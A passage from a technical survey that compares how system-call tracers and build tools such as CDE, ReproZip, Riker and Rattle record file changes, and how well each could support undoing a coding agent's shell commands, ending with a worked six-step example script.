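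3. The kernel opens the file and empties it. The Open Group's *open, openat*, part of the POSIX standard for Unix systems, requires a successful open with this flag to reduce a regular file's length to 0.
4. The kernel stops the shell again. CDE finds that the call succeeded and copies an empty file.

CDE copies a file after the system call returns. This suits a packager, because the result shows whether the file exists, and opening a file only to read it doesn't change its contents. `truncate` has the same problem as `O_TRUNC`, because the kernel has already shortened the file when CDE copies it.

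A command may also read a file and later overwrite it, as when a script reads `notes.txt`, closes it, and reopens it to write a new version. CDE adds the file to the package at the first open, when it still has its old contents. But CDE's copying routine, in Debian's *okapi.c*, tries to create a hard link and copies the file only if that fails. An earlier version of the code, in Debian's *cde.c*, does the same, and the stated reason is efficiency. Because a hard link refers to the same file, the script also empties the packaged version when it empties `notes.txt`.

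A hard link can't connect two file systems, so if the package is on another disk, CDE makes a real copy when the script first reads `notes.txt`. When the script opens the file again, the routine finds that the name already exists in the package and leaves the copy alone, so the old version survives. According to Debian's *CDE(1)* (2012), the `-o` option sets the output directory, so a user could deliberately put the package on another disk. This still wouldn't preserve the old version of any file that the command overwrote without accessing it beforehand.

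CDE's package also loses files that the traced command deletes. Suppose a script checks the size of `notes.txt` and then deletes it. When the script checks the file, CDE adds it to the package, usually as a hard link, which is a second name for the same contents. Deleting `notes.txt` removes only the original name, so the package still holds the contents needed to undo the deletion. CDE then repeats the deletion in the package, which removes the second name and the contents. A real copy would be deleted in the same way.

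Renaming has a similar effect. If the package holds copies of both `draft.txt` and `notes.txt`, and a script renames the first to the second, CDE also renames the copy of `draft.txt`, which replaces the copy of the old `notes.txt`.

Repeating these changes keeps temporary files out of the package, but it could also remove files the program needs. If a program reads its instructions from `job.txt` and then deletes the file, the finished package presumably lacks `job.txt`, and the program would fail on Bob's machine.

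An undo recorder could make better use of hard links. Just before a command deletes a file or renames another file over it, the recorder could add a hard link to it in a private directory on the same file system. This would preserve even a very large file almost instantly, because it copies no data. Before a command writes to a file in place, the recorder would need to make a real copy.

### CDE's tests and limits

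Guo and Engler ran 18 packages on six Linux distributions, whose kernels dated from 2006 to 2010. Of the 108 combinations, 107 worked. The exception was a virtual reality program that failed on Fedora Core 8 with a known graphics error. They counted a run as successful if the program appeared to work correctly, which for batch programs meant identical output on every distribution.

This is good evidence that CDE finds the files a program needs to repeat a run. It doesn't show whether CDE records changes to files, because a package can pass the test even if the packager misses every deletion.

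Guo and Engler also compared CDE with a static search, which looks for library names in program files without running them. They automated the usual manual method with two standard utilities, `ldd` and `strings`. The static search found fewer libraries than CDE in all but four of the benchmarks. For the mathematics library graph-tool, it found 9, while CDE found 149.

Hermes Agent's list of destructive commands is also a static method. It misses deletions made by a Python script for much the same reason that `strings` misses a library whose name the program builds at run time.

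In five informal timings, programs ran slower from a package than normally, with slowdowns ranging from 2% for the bug finder klee to 28% for pads, a tool for processing data files. The timings cover running a package, with every path redirected, but not creating one. The slowdown grows with the number of system calls per second. Guo and Engler had heard of ptrace slowing programs down tenfold or more, but had not yet done a rigorous stress test.

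CDE packages the files that a program uses in the runs it traces, plus any whose names it finds by searching program files. If Bob changes the dataset and the script then needs another library, the package won't contain that library. Finding the files needed for every possible run is an undecidable problem, meaning that no program can solve it in all cases. Alice can add files by hand or run more commands in the same directory to add the files they use.

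This limit hardly matters for undo, because a recorder only has to reverse what one run did. Other limits still apply. As with strace, a traced process can't trace another process. CDE also has an `-f` option that skips child processes, which would leave out most of what an agent's shell command does, since the shell starts nearly every other program as a child.

### ReproZip's database

A CDE package contains a program's files but doesn't record which process used which file. The `-c` option adds only a log of the order in which CDE copied the files. ReproZip, a later packager from New York University, keeps a much fuller record.

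Chirigati, Shasha and Freire (2013) describe the first version of *ReproZip*, which traced system calls with SystemTap, a Linux monitoring tool, and stored the results in a database. It arranged the processes in a tree and recorded each one's arguments, its working directory and the files it had read and written. Users could query this record, remove files from the package, and pack the same experiment again without rerunning it. The package for one experiment, on a graphics algorithm, was about 40 MB, while a virtual machine containing the same experiment was about 3 GB.

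Chirigati and colleagues also criticised CDE for slowing down packaged programs by changing their system calls. ReproZip traces a program only on the original machine. On the second machine, the user can unpack the files into an environment such as a chroot, a Docker container or a virtual machine and run the program there without a tracer.

Current versions use ptrace and an SQLite database. According to ReproZip's *Trace Database Schema*, the database has three tables:

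| Table | One row for each | Main columns |
|---|---|---|
| `processes` | process or thread | parent, starting time, exit code |
| `opened_files` | successful access to a file | path, time, access mode, process |
| `executed_files` | successful start of a program | path, time, process, arguments, environment variables, working directory |

The access mode is a number that combines one or more of these values:

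| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `FILE_READ` (1) | the process read the file |
| `FILE_WRITE` (2) | the process wrote the file |
| `FILE_WDIR` (4) | the process used the directory as its working directory |
| `FILE_STAT` (8) | the process looked up only the file's metadata |
| `FILE_LINK` (16) | the process used a link itself and not its target |

Debian's *database.h*, from ReproZip's source code, adds a sixth value, `FILE_SOCKET` (32), for local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange messages.

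Suppose a shell script starts `clean.py`, which reads `sales.csv`, removes duplicate rows and writes the result back to the same file. In simplified form, `opened_files` would then include these rows:

```
time   process   mode         path
101    2         FILE_READ    /home/ana/project/sales.csv
102    2         FILE_WRITE   /home/ana/project/sales.csv
```

The `processes` table would show that process 1, the shell, started process 2. A tool can follow these parent links to trace any recorded change back to the original command. Hermes Agent lacks this information. The recorded times also preserve the order of accesses, which the build tool fabricate discards. Debian's *database.c* takes the times from a clock that counts in nanoseconds and never moves backwards, but doesn't give the date or time of day.

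ReproZip's database doesn't store files' contents or hashes of them, so an undo tool couldn't use it to recover the duplicate rows. ReproZip also doesn't record failed accesses, so it has no equivalent of tup's ghost nodes, but undo doesn't need them.

ReproZip writes all its rows to an SQLite database in a single transaction, which it commits when tracing ends. If the computer crashes or someone kills the tracer halfway through a command, SQLite discards the uncommitted rows, leaving the command's changes on the disk with no record of them. An undo recorder would have to save each entry before allowing the change it describes.

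### How ReproZip stores renames and deletions

None of the access modes stands for a rename or a deletion. Debian's *syscalls.c*, which contains the part of ReproZip 1.3.2 that interprets system calls, stores a rename as two accesses. If a Python script renames `draft.txt` to `notes.txt`, the tracer adds these rows:

```
FILE_READ  + FILE_LINK    /home/ana/draft.txt
FILE_WRITE + FILE_LINK    /home/ana/notes.txt
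```

The same function handles hard links. If the script had made `notes.txt` a hard link to `draft.txt`, the rows would be identical to those for the rename. This matters little for a packager, since the rows show in both cases that one file came from the other, but it is critical for undo. Deleting `notes.txt` reverses a hard link, but after a rename it would delete the file's only remaining name. A tool could tell the two apart by checking whether `draft.txt` still exists, as long as no later command had created or deleted a file of that name. The rows also don't show whether the rename overwrote an older `notes.txt`.

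On ordinary 64-bit PCs, the tracer has no entry for `renameat2`, although its list for 32-bit programs includes the call. `mv` uses this call to move a file to an unused name, so the database contains neither of the two rows for such a move.

The tracer does not record deletions in the database. When a program calls `unlink`, the tracer logs that the process used an unhandled system call, followed by the path. GNU `rm` normally calls `unlinkat` instead, and the message for that call omits the path. Calls to `truncate`, `chmod` and `rmdir` also produce only log messages.

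ReproZip treats most calls that give a path relative to an open directory the same way, so the access is missing from the database. This is still better than fabricate's handling, which can record the wrong file. ReproZip can record a wrong path, though, if a process changes its working directory with `fchdir`. The tracer logs the call but doesn't update its record of the directory, so it resolves later relative paths from the old one. CDE handles `fchdir` correctly.

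ReproZip's tracer does examine a file before one kind of call. When a program asks to open a file for both reading and writing, the tracer checks at ptrace's first stop whether the file exists. If the file doesn't exist, ReproZip later records the access as only a write, because the program can't have needed any earlier contents. An undo recorder would have to copy the file at that first stop, but ReproZip doesn't copy it. For files that a program opens only for writing, ReproZip doesn't check existence either.

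### When ReproZip copies the contents

Making a ReproZip package takes three steps, as ReproZip's user guide explains:

1. `reprozip trace` runs the command and fills the database.
2. The user can edit a configuration file that lists the files to pack, for example to remove passwords or large datasets.
3. `reprozip pack` copies the listed files into the package.

The copying may happen long after the command has ended. The guide warns users not to change any file the experiment used until they have packed it, because the package would then contain the changed version. But the experiment itself can change a file it uses. `clean.py` removes the duplicate rows from `sales.csv`, so the package would contain the cleaned data, and a colleague who unpacked it and ran the script would find no duplicates to remove.

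ReproZip's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that if an experiment modifies a database, the package contains the modified data, because ReproZip doesn't save the state of files. CDE's later copies begin while the command is running, so they sometimes contain an old version of a file, but ReproZip's never do if the command has already changed the file.

ReproZip can put multiple runs in one package, but it stores each shared file only once. If one command changes `sales.csv` and a second changes it again, the package contains only the version that exists at packing time. To let a user undo only the second command, a recorder would need the version from between the two.

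ReproZip tries to leave out log and temporary files automatically, but leaves users to check for sensitive information. An undo recorder would also copy sensitive files, such as `.env` files with passwords, whenever an agent changed them. Without those copies, the changes couldn't be undone, so the recorder should store them where other users can't read them and delete them after a set time.

### Services outside the process tree

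A tracer that follows a process tree can miss work that the command causes but doesn't do itself. Suppose a user traces the command that starts the MySQL database server:

```
reprozip trace systemctl start mysql
```

`systemctl` is a small client program that sends a request to systemd, which manages background services on most Linux distributions and has been running since the machine started. systemd then starts the server as its own child process, not as a child of `systemctl`, so ptrace doesn't attach ReproZip to it. According to ReproZip's *Troubleshooting*, the package contains the client but nothing that the server used.

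The documented workaround is to start the server's program directly:

```
reprozip trace /usr/bin/mysqld
```

The user then has to work out the options that systemd would normally supply. Running the older startup script in `/etc/init.d` isn't enough, because on a machine with systemd such scripts call `systemctl`.

The recommended way to package an experiment with its database in ReproZip is to trace a script that starts the server in the background, runs the experiment and shuts the server down. This makes the server part of the traced process tree. The method works only for servers on the same machine, since ReproZip can't trace across a network.

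Coding agents can run into the same problem with Docker. A user might expect a tracer to record this command's deletion of `notes.txt` from the project:

```
docker run -v "$PWD:/work" alpine rm /work/notes.txt
```

But `docker` is also a client. It requests a container from Docker's background service, and a process started by that service deletes the file. Even a recorder that handled every system call correctly would miss the deletion, because ptrace would follow only the client. Comparing snapshots of the project directory would reveal the deletion regardless of which process made it.

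The workaround is less practical here because Docker's service normally runs all the time and serves other programs too. A recorder could trace the service from the start, but would then have to separate the agent's containers from all the others.

A recorder could at least detect that a command had contacted another process. When a program connects to a local socket, ReproZip adds the socket's path to `opened_files` with the modes `FILE_SOCKET` and `FILE_WRITE`. For the Docker command, this row would identify the socket of Docker's service. Because many harmless programs also use local sockets, the recorder would need a list of services that can change files. It could then mark the change record as possibly incomplete whenever a command contacts one of them. ReproZip reports connections to other machines only in its log messages, and CDE ignores connections while making a package.

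If the agent runs in a container, a security policy may disable ptrace, and ReproZip then stops with an error. In Docker, the user can allow tracing with `--cap-add=SYS_PTRACE`. The tracer also supports only Intel-compatible processors, so it won't compile for a Linux machine with an ARM chip.

### Sciunit, CDE-SP and Deptective

Later research tools copied files as CDE does and also recorded provenance, meaning where the files came from and how programs used them. CDE-SP, an extension of CDE, records the origins of a package's software, which helps users combine packages.

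Sciunit copies every file a program refers to and keeps a log. Each line of the log gives a time, a process, a type of system call and a path, and the log also shows which processes started others. In *Documenting Computing Environments for Reproducible Experiments*, Chuah, Deeds and colleagues (2019) used such logs to generate Dockerfiles, which are lists of instructions for building a container. For each library in a log, their program looked up the package that supplies it and added an instruction to install that package.

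Chuah and colleagues tested this on 29 scientific projects. All of them ran from Sciunit's copied files, but only about three-quarters worked in the containers built from the instructions. They attribute most of the failures in C and C++ projects to networking, which the log doesn't cover. Their method also relied on guesswork to identify the Python packages a program used, because Python checks for many packages it never loads and the log doesn't show which ones it loaded. Tracing in more detail would solve this but slow the program down further.

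Deptective, released by the security company Trail of Bits in July 2025, uses traces to find software that is missing from a machine. It relies on the failed accesses that ReproZip leaves out. Trail of Bits' *Investigate your dependencies with Deptective* describes the procedure:

1. Deptective runs the command under strace in a Docker container and records each file that the command looked for but didn't find.
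2. If the command fails, Deptective searches the Linux distribution's index for packages that contain those files.
3. It installs one candidate in a new copy of the container and traces the command again.
4. If the trace is the same as before, it discards that container and tries another package. If the trace is different, it keeps the package and takes a snapshot of the container as the starting point for the next attempt.
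5. It continues until the command succeeds or no candidates remain, going back to earlier choices if necessary.

Installing a package can change hundreds of files, and Deptective may have to reverse many installations before it finds the right combination. It reverses an installation by deleting the container and starting again from the last snapshot, rather than by using the trace, so it needs no list of what the installation changed.

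## How complete the records are, and what they cost

Unlike Deptective, an undo tool that works from a trace can't reverse a change the trace missed. Most published tests of traced records were designed to find faults in build scripts, not in tracers, but their results also give some idea of how reliable the records are.

### Comparing a trace with a rebuild

In Licker and Rice's tests of incremental builds, their program mkcheck used a trace of one full build to predict which files each later build should update. If it updates the timestamp of `page.h` and runs make again, there are four possible results:

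| | Trace links `page.h` to `report` | Trace has no link |
|---|---|---|
| make rebuilds `report` | no warning | warning of an unnecessary rebuild |
| make does nothing | warning of a missing dependency | no warning |

If the tracer misses a file read, mkcheck wrongly warns about a build script that lists the file as a dependency and gives no warning about one that omits it.

Licker and Rice searched GitHub for roughly 500 projects with handwritten makefiles or custom build rules, and tested those that met further conditions, such as compiling with few or no changes. In Redis, a database, 87 of the 545 files they tested led to an incomplete rebuild and 4 to an unnecessary one. In the Linux kernel, 6 of the 27 files led to an incomplete rebuild and 11 to an unnecessary one.

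They checked the warnings by hand. In 10 projects they repaired the build rules, and the warnings disappeared. Where they couldn't make a repair, they put a breaking change into an input file, and the incremental build still succeeded because it hadn't recompiled anything. These checks are good evidence that the accesses in the trace were real, but they provide little evidence about whether the trace missed any, because there were too many files to search for missing accesses by hand.

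Three projects produced false warnings because the trace links every file a process reads to every file it writes. In one of them, FreeNOS, the build tool's own process copied many files, and all 54 tested files triggered warnings of both kinds. Java builds have the same problem, since build tools such as Maven run the compiler inside their own process. Undo doesn't require knowing which input led to which output. But if an agent keeps one Python process open for several tasks, a per-process record can't separate the changes made by each task.

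Licker and Rice also tried their tracer on nine build tools. Bazel deadlocked because the tracer forced Bazel's parallel threads to make system calls one at a time. An undo recorder built the same way could hang an agent's command that would otherwise have worked.

### Comparing a trace with the declarations

Running a separate build for each input can take hours or even days. *A Model for Detecting Faults in Build Specifications* (Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2020) describes BuildFS, which needs only one full build to detect faults. It compares the files each build task accessed with those the build script declares. On Make projects, BuildFS was a median of 39 times as fast as mkcheck.

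The paper reports issues in 324 of 612 projects that use Make or Gradle, a build tool common in Java and Android development. Developers of 47 projects confirmed and fixed more than 230 of the issues (the paper gives both 237 and 247).

In one of these projects, nf-tower, two Gradle tasks write an archive with the same name. The task `jar` packs only the project's own classes, while `shadowJar` also includes the libraries they need. The build script doesn't set their order, so Gradle may run `jar` last and replace the complete archive with the smaller one. To recover the complete archive, a user would need a copy made after `shadowJar` wrote it and before `jar` replaced it.

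Gradle runs many tasks in one process, so process IDs can't show which task performed a file operation. BuildFS therefore instruments the build to add special function calls to the trace among the file operations. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) explains that BuildFS needs these calls to match the operations to tasks. An agent that keeps one shell open for a whole session could use similar markers at the start and end of each command.

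Like mkcheck's results, BuildFS's don't show how many file accesses the tracer missed. BuildFS warns about an undeclared access only if the tracer records it, so the confirmed issues show only that the recorded accesses were real. A better test for undo would be to take a full snapshot before and after each command and check whether the trace accounts for every difference.

### Conflicts between commands

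Even a complete record of one command may not be enough to undo it safely if other commands used the same files. The build system Rattle has to detect a similar problem. Like fabricate, it traces an ordinary list of commands and skips those whose files haven't changed since the last build.

Suppose a script contains these two commands:

```
echo 1 > count.txt
echo 2 > count.txt
```

After the build, `count.txt` contains 2. In the next build, Rattle detects that the first command's output has changed and runs the command again. This changes the second command's output, so Rattle runs that one too. Both commands run again in every later build for the same reason.

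*Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* calls such a conflict a hazard and defines three kinds:

- **Write-write:** two commands write to the same file, as above.
- **Read-write:** a command writes to a file that an earlier command has read. For example, `wc -l notes.txt > count.txt` counts the lines in `notes.txt`, and then `cp draft.txt notes.txt` replaces the file.
- **Speculative-write-read:** Rattle starts some commands before the script reaches them, so that they can run in parallel with others. This hazard occurs if such a command writes to a file and the script then reads that file before it has asked for the early command.

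The Rattle paper argues that if a script has no hazards and its commands always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, then running the commands in any other order without hazards leaves the same files. Rattle can therefore run commands early without changing the result.

An undo tool could use the same lists of reads and writes to decide whether a user can undo one command and keep a later one, but it would need different rules:

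| Earlier command A, later command B | In a build | If the user undoes only A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B write the same file | hazard | restoring the contents from before A also removes B's change |
| A writes a file that B reads | ordinary dependency | the tool can restore the file, but B's results may no longer match it |
| A reads a file that B writes | hazard | no conflict |

In the `count.txt` example, the user can undo the second command alone, which restores the 1. If the first command created the file, undoing only that command would delete the file, including the 2 that the second command wrote. The tool should refuse to do this, or offer to undo both commands in reverse order.

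The dependency in the middle row is normal in a build but can mislead a user. Suppose A changes the page width in `page.h` and B compiles the program. If the tool then restores `page.h` but leaves `report` alone, the source has the old width and the program has the new one. The tool could warn the user that B read `page.h`.

Rattle gets the list of files a command accessed only after the command finishes, and the list doesn't include the time of each access. If one command writes a file and another reads it, Rattle therefore requires the writer to finish before the reader starts. For commands that an agent runs in parallel, an undo tool would need either the same rule or a tracer that records when each access happened.

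Rattle would itself benefit from an undo function. If starting a command early causes a hazard, Rattle stops and runs the build again without starting anything early. This works unless the command has changed a source file. In the paper's example, the script only runs `gcc -c main.c`, but Rattle first runs `echo 1 >> main.c`, a command from an earlier build. Restarting the build doesn't remove the extra line. Rattle's developers expect this to be very rare, since Rattle only starts a command early if it was part of the build before. They also expect that the user could probably repair the file easily.

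The features they want in a better tracer include exact times, notice of each access as it happens, and a way to run their own code at that moment. With those features, a tool could save `main.c` before the command changed it.

### What Riker records and saves

Rattle tracks only files, which can leave an old program in use. *Riker* (Curtsinger and Barowy, 2022) gives an example in which one command compiles `prog.c` into `a.out`, a second creates the directory `dir`, and a third moves `a.out` into `dir`. After an edit to `prog.c`, Rattle creates a new `a.out` in the current directory but leaves the old one in `dir`.

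Their own build system, Riker, also tracks directories, symbolic links, pipes and sockets. It turns each system call it traces into a few statements about paths, contents and metadata. For a compiler that reads `page.h` and writes `report`, the transcript would look roughly like this:

```
look up  page.h    success
check    page.h    owner and permissions
check    page.h    hash 3c6e, no saved copy
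look up  report    create or empty the file
update   report    hash 0545, copy saved
```

On the next build, Riker checks these statements and reruns the compiler if any result has changed. The transcript includes failed lookups, so a new `local/page.h` also triggers a rebuild. If the compiler doesn't need to run but `report` is missing, Riker restores it from the saved copy.

Riker can save several versions of one file. The compiler gcc may write a temporary file, pass it to the assembler, and then reuse the name for the next source file. Because the transcript is in order, Riker can determine which version each command needs.

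This comes closer to a change record than the other build tools' lists:

| Change | What Riker records | What undo still needs |
|---|---|---|
| new file | a new entry in a directory | nothing more |
| new contents | the new hash and usually a copy | the old contents |
| new permissions | the new owner and permissions | the old ones, if no earlier check recorded them |
| deletion | the removal of a directory entry | the file's contents |

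Riker presumably records a rename as one directory entry removed and another added for the same file. A hard link would only add an entry, so Riker, unlike ReproZip, should be able to tell the two apart.

However, Riker saves only the file contents that commands write. In the paper's transcript, the hand-written source file has a hash but no saved copy, since a build should never have to restore it. If one command reformats a hand-written `notes.txt` and a later command empties it, a tool could use Riker's copies to undo the second change but not the first. Riker also deletes saved files that its current transcript no longer needs, so the cache doesn't keep a lasting history.

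*Leveraging System Call Interposition for Low-Level Process Manipulation* (Navarro Leija, 2022) describes another system, ProcessCache, which skips programs whose inputs haven't changed. It uses the ordered list of a program's system calls to derive the conditions that held before the program ran and those that held afterwards. For `rm notes.txt`, the file would exist before but not afterwards. Undo needs both sets of conditions, but ProcessCache copies only output files, so it couldn't restore `notes.txt` either.

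Curtsinger and Barowy tested Riker on 14 projects by running each project's test suite. The programs Riker built passed the same tests as those built by the original build systems. For six of the projects, the tests were run after a full build and 100 incremental builds based on real commits. These results show that Riker can keep programs up to date, but they wouldn't reveal a missed change to a file that no test uses.

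Riker also checks its record more directly. It predicts the result of each operation from its model of the file system and warns if the actual system call returns something else. If Riker missed the deletion of `notes.txt`, it would predict that a later attempt to open the file would succeed, and warn when the attempt failed. The experiments produced no such warnings. The check can find a gap only if a later command uses the same file, but an undo recorder could compare its model with the whole project directory after each command.

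### Finding the command that caused a difference

A user who finds a damaged file may want to know which command damaged it. *Root Cause Localization for Unreproducible Builds via Causality Analysis*, by Ren, Liu and colleagues, studies a related question. Projects such as Debian build the same package twice under different conditions and check whether the results are identical. If they aren't, the paper's tool, RepTrace, uses strace logs to look for the cause.

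One example is the game airstrike, whose program file differed between two builds. RepTrace can follow the difference backwards:

1. The linker created the program from 42 compiled files, all identical in both builds.
2. The linker's arguments listed those files in a different order.
3. The order came from the linker's parent processes, and originally from make.
4. make had read the list through a pipe from `find`, which doesn't guarantee any particular order.

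Sorting the output of `find` fixed the problem. The trace contained 380 processes, which would have been a lot for a developer to read by hand.

RepTrace ranks the commands that might be responsible. On 180 Debian packages, it ranked a true cause first in 66% of cases and in the top ten in 90%. These results depended heavily on two methods of removing irrelevant links. RepTrace ignores writes that were identical in both builds, and it links a process to its parent only if similar data appears in both processes. With neither method and no parent-child links, those figures fell to 9% and 15%.

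Finding which of an agent's commands wrote a file is easier than RepTrace's task if the tool records each process's parent, as ReproZip does. We therefore can't use RepTrace's accuracy to estimate how often such a tool would fail to find the right command.

But sometimes the command to undo ran before the one that wrote the bad file. Suppose `summary.txt` has the wrong total because an earlier command deleted rows from `sales.csv`. Undoing the command that wrote the summary would leave the sales data damaged. To find the earlier command, the tool has to trace back through reads and writes as RepTrace does, but it usually has no second run to compare against. When Ren and colleagues turned off only the comparison between builds, RepTrace ranked a true cause first in only 4% of cases. An undo tool should therefore show the user the earlier commands that could have contributed, rather than pick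 one automatically.

### Why the cost depends on system calls

Tracing with ptrace delays each system call it stops. An ordinary call switches from the program to the kernel and back. According to Licker and Rice, ptrace adds at least four more switches between the kernel and the tracer. It adds no delay while the program is only calculating.

If a program normally makes *r* traced calls per second, and tracing adds *c* seconds to each, its running time grows by a factor of about

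1 + *r* × *c*

If each call takes an extra 20 microseconds, a program that makes 1,000 calls per second would take 2% longer, and one that makes 50,000 would take twice as long.

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) presents DetTrace, a tool designed to make programs produce the same results on every run. DetTrace uses ptrace to intercept system calls and replaces results that would vary, such as the time of day. Debian packages took 3.49 times as long overall to build under DetTrace, with an average of more than 840,000 system call events per build. In a sample of 860 packages, the slowdown generally increased with the number of system calls per second. The bioinformatics program clustal, which spends most of its time calculating, took less than 2% longer with 16 processes.

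The slowdown also depends on the type of call. Two other bioinformatics programs, hmmer and raxml, averaged more than 55,000 calls per second. With 16 processes, hmmer took 1.56 times as long under DetTrace, and raxml took 6.2 times as long. raxml often writes to standard output, and DetTrace needs extra steps to handle calls that might have to wait, such as these writes.

DetTrace also runs system calls one at a time, so its slowdowns are larger than recording alone would cause. An agent's user could still expect a similar pattern, with installing a package of thousands of small files slowing down much more than a long calculation.

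### Stopping fewer calls

Much of this overhead comes from calls that a recorder doesn't need to examine. Linux's seccomp-bpf facility lets a tracer install a small filter in the kernel that checks each call and stops the process only for those the tracer has selected. As Navarro Leija explains, the tracer can also decide at ptrace's first stop whether it needs the second one.

For undo, the filter could let `read` and `write` through, because the recorder would already have copied the file when the process opened it for writing. It could also let through `openat` calls that open a file only for reading, since it can check their flags. It can't do this for `openat2`, whose flags are in the program's memory, where the filter can't read them. To be safe, the filter should stop every call that the recorder's developers haven't marked as harmless, including calls newer than the recorder.

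Riker uses a filter to trace only 75 system calls, but Curtsinger and Barowy found that this was still slow. They added a preloaded library for frequent calls such as `open` and `stat`, and kept ptrace for the rest. Shal had once considered a similar design for tup. In a build of the caching program memcached, Riker's library handled 95% of the traced calls and cut the overhead from 16.9% to 7.8%. If a program such as `gofmt` bypasses the library, ptrace still catches its calls.

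Newer Linux facilities offer other ways to intercept calls. Davoli and Berardi (2025), in *Status and Desiderata for Syscall Tracing and Virtualization Support*, timed 1,000 runs of a very short test with each method:

| Method | Total time |
|---|---|
| no interception | 0.99 s |
| ptrace | 5.99 s |
| ptrace with a seccomp filter | 4.34 s |
| seccomp user notification | 4.59 s |
| system call user dispatch | 0.91 s |
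| purelibc, a library | 0.97 s |

With *seccomp user notification*, the kernel notifies another program of a system call, and that program carries out the call and returns the result. The program could therefore save a file before carrying out the call. In this test, the method was slightly slower than ptrace with a filter, and it is harder to program because the two processes have to exchange open files.

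With *system call user dispatch*, the kernel sends the call back to the process that made it, which handles it with its own code. purelibc also works inside the process, by intercepting calls in the C library. Both appear to add almost no running time, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The other methods start a separate tracer for each run, and the commands shown for the two fast methods leave out the `cat` program used in the test without interception. This omission may be why user dispatch appears faster than no interception at all. Davoli and Berardi warn that a program can escape from a weak method such as purelibc, so purelibc alone wouldn't be a reliable basis for undo.

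Results from whole builds give a better idea of what a user would notice:

| Tool | Method | Test | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle | preloaded library | memcached build | under 1% |
| Riker | ptrace, filter and preloaded library | 14 projects | 8.8% (median) |
| RepTrace | strace | 180 Debian packages | 85% (from median times) |
| mkcheck | ptrace | full builds with four threads | about 100% |
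| DetTrace | ptrace and filter, with changed results | Debian packages | 249% |

An earlier version of Riker, described in *LaForge*, had a median overhead of 16.1%. Waf's author measured an overhead of 57% with strace, and CDE's packaged programs ran 2–28% slower. Small differences between these results mean little because the tests used different machines and projects. The memcached test is more informative because it compares Riker with and without its library on the same build.

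Riker's overhead also varied with the kind of build. It was highest for projects that build many small programs, such as the GNU core utilities. For the compiler project LLVM, it was 4% with one job at a time (about three minutes on a 77-minute build) and 22.2% with four parallel jobs. Curtsinger and Barowy suspect the overhead rises with parallel jobs because Riker keeps one processor core busy while it waits for the next call, and they plan to fix this.

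None of these figures includes the overhead of saving files before a command changes them. In Navarro Leija's tests of ProcessCache on bioinformatics programs, hashing input files and copying output files added the most overhead. An undo recorder could skip the hashing but would still have to copy files. ProcessCache can copy finished outputs in the background while the program continues, whereas an undo recorder has to finish copying a file before the command overwrites it.

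## One agent command run through all five tools

The published timings and tests cover builds and packaged programs. A coding agent's command is often more mixed. Suppose an agent writes this script, `task.sh`, and runs it in the directory `/home/ana/project`:

```
#!/bin/sh
sed -i 's/debug: true/debug: false/' config.yml
rm old.sql
mv notes.txt docs/
git config user.name "Agent"
echo 'export APP_ENV=dev' >> /home/ana/.bashrc
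systemctl --user restart app
```

The `git` line changes a setting in `.git/config`. The last line restarts one of the user's background services, which rewrites its database, `app.db`, in the project directory when it starts.

The results below are a derivation from source code and documentation, not an experiment. They assume these versions:

- fabricate 1.29.3
- tup 0.8, with its manual of July 2026
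- Bazel 9.0, with its Linux sandbox
- the copy of CDE that Debian distributes, whose manual page dates from 2012
- ReproZip 1.3.2

The machine is an x86-64 PC running Linux, with a recent glibc, GNU sed, Git, and version 9.1 or later of the GNU core utilities. The project and the home directory are on the same file system, and `docs` doesn't contain a `notes.txt` yet. CDE might be too old to run on this machine, but we assume in the derivation that it does.

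### The system calls behind the six steps

What the ptrace-based tools record depends on which system calls each program makes. In shortened form, the important ones should be:

```
sed         openat(AT_FDCWD, "config.yml", O_RDONLY)
            openat(AT_FDCWD, "./sedq7Rk2f", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL)
            rename("./sedq7Rk2f", "config.yml")
rm          unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "old.sql", 0)
mv          openat(AT_FDCWD, "docs/", O_RDONLY|O_PATH|O_DIRECTORY)
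            renameat2(AT_FDCWD, "notes.txt", 3, "notes.txt", RENAME_NOREPLACE)
git         openat(AT_FDCWD, ".git/config.lock", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL)
            rename(".git/config.lock", ".git/config")
sh          openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/.bashrc", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_APPEND)
systemctl   connect(3, the socket of the user's systemd)
```

GNU `sed -i` writes the new text to a temporary file and renames that file over the original. Git does the same with its config file, using `config.lock` as the temporary file. Neither program opens the original for writing.

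This list is based on how the programs normally work, not on a trace of this script. A user could check it on a particular machine with `strace -f ./task.sh`. Some of the results could change with a different version of one of these programs. For example, if `mv` called plain `rename`, fabricate and ReproZip would have something to record.

The system call used to rename a file also depends on the processor. sed and Git both call the C library function `rename()`, and the library chooses the system call. Mojo's *rename.c*, from a C library other than glibc, follows the usual arrangement, in which the function makes the `rename` system call if the platform has one and `renameat` otherwise. x86-64 has `rename`, but 64-bit ARM doesn't.

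### Results

| Step | fabricate | tup | Bazel | CDE | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit `config.yml` | records a hash of the new contents; old contents lost | reports an error and discards the edit; old contents stay | discards the edit; old contents stay | packages the new version; old contents lost | records a read and a write; old contents lost |
| 2. Delete `old.sql` | no record; contents lost | not documented | deletes only a link; file stays | deletes its own copy too; contents lost | logs a message without the path; contents lost |
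| 3. Move `notes.txt` | no record | not documented | moves only a link; file stays | no record | no record |
| 4. Change `.git/config` | filters it out; old contents lost | shows a warning; old contents lost | step fails; old contents stay | packages the new version; old contents lost | records a read and a write; old contents lost |
| 5. Append to `.bashrc` | filters it out | no record | step fails; file unchanged | packages the file, with the new line | records a write |
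| 6. Service rewrites `app.db` | no record; old contents lost | no record until its next scan; old contents lost | no record; old contents lost | no record; old contents lost | records the connection but not the file; old contents lost |

Steps 3 and 5 don't destroy any file contents. A tool can undo the move with just the old and new names. It can undo the append by cutting `.bashrc` back to its earlier length, but none of the five tools records that length.

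The tools in the table preserve a file's old contents only when they keep the edit or deletion out of the project.

### fabricate's one recorded change

On x86-64, fabricate records only one of the six changes, the edit to `config.yml`. The entry in `.deps` should look like this:

```
"./task.sh": {
    "config.yml": "output-...",
    "docs":       "input-...",
    "task.sh":    "input-..."
}
```

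sed's call to `rename` puts `config.yml` in the record as an output. fabricate also finds the temporary file in the log but drops it, because no file of that name exists by the time it reads the log. It computes the hash of `config.yml` after the script has ended, so the hash describes the new contents.

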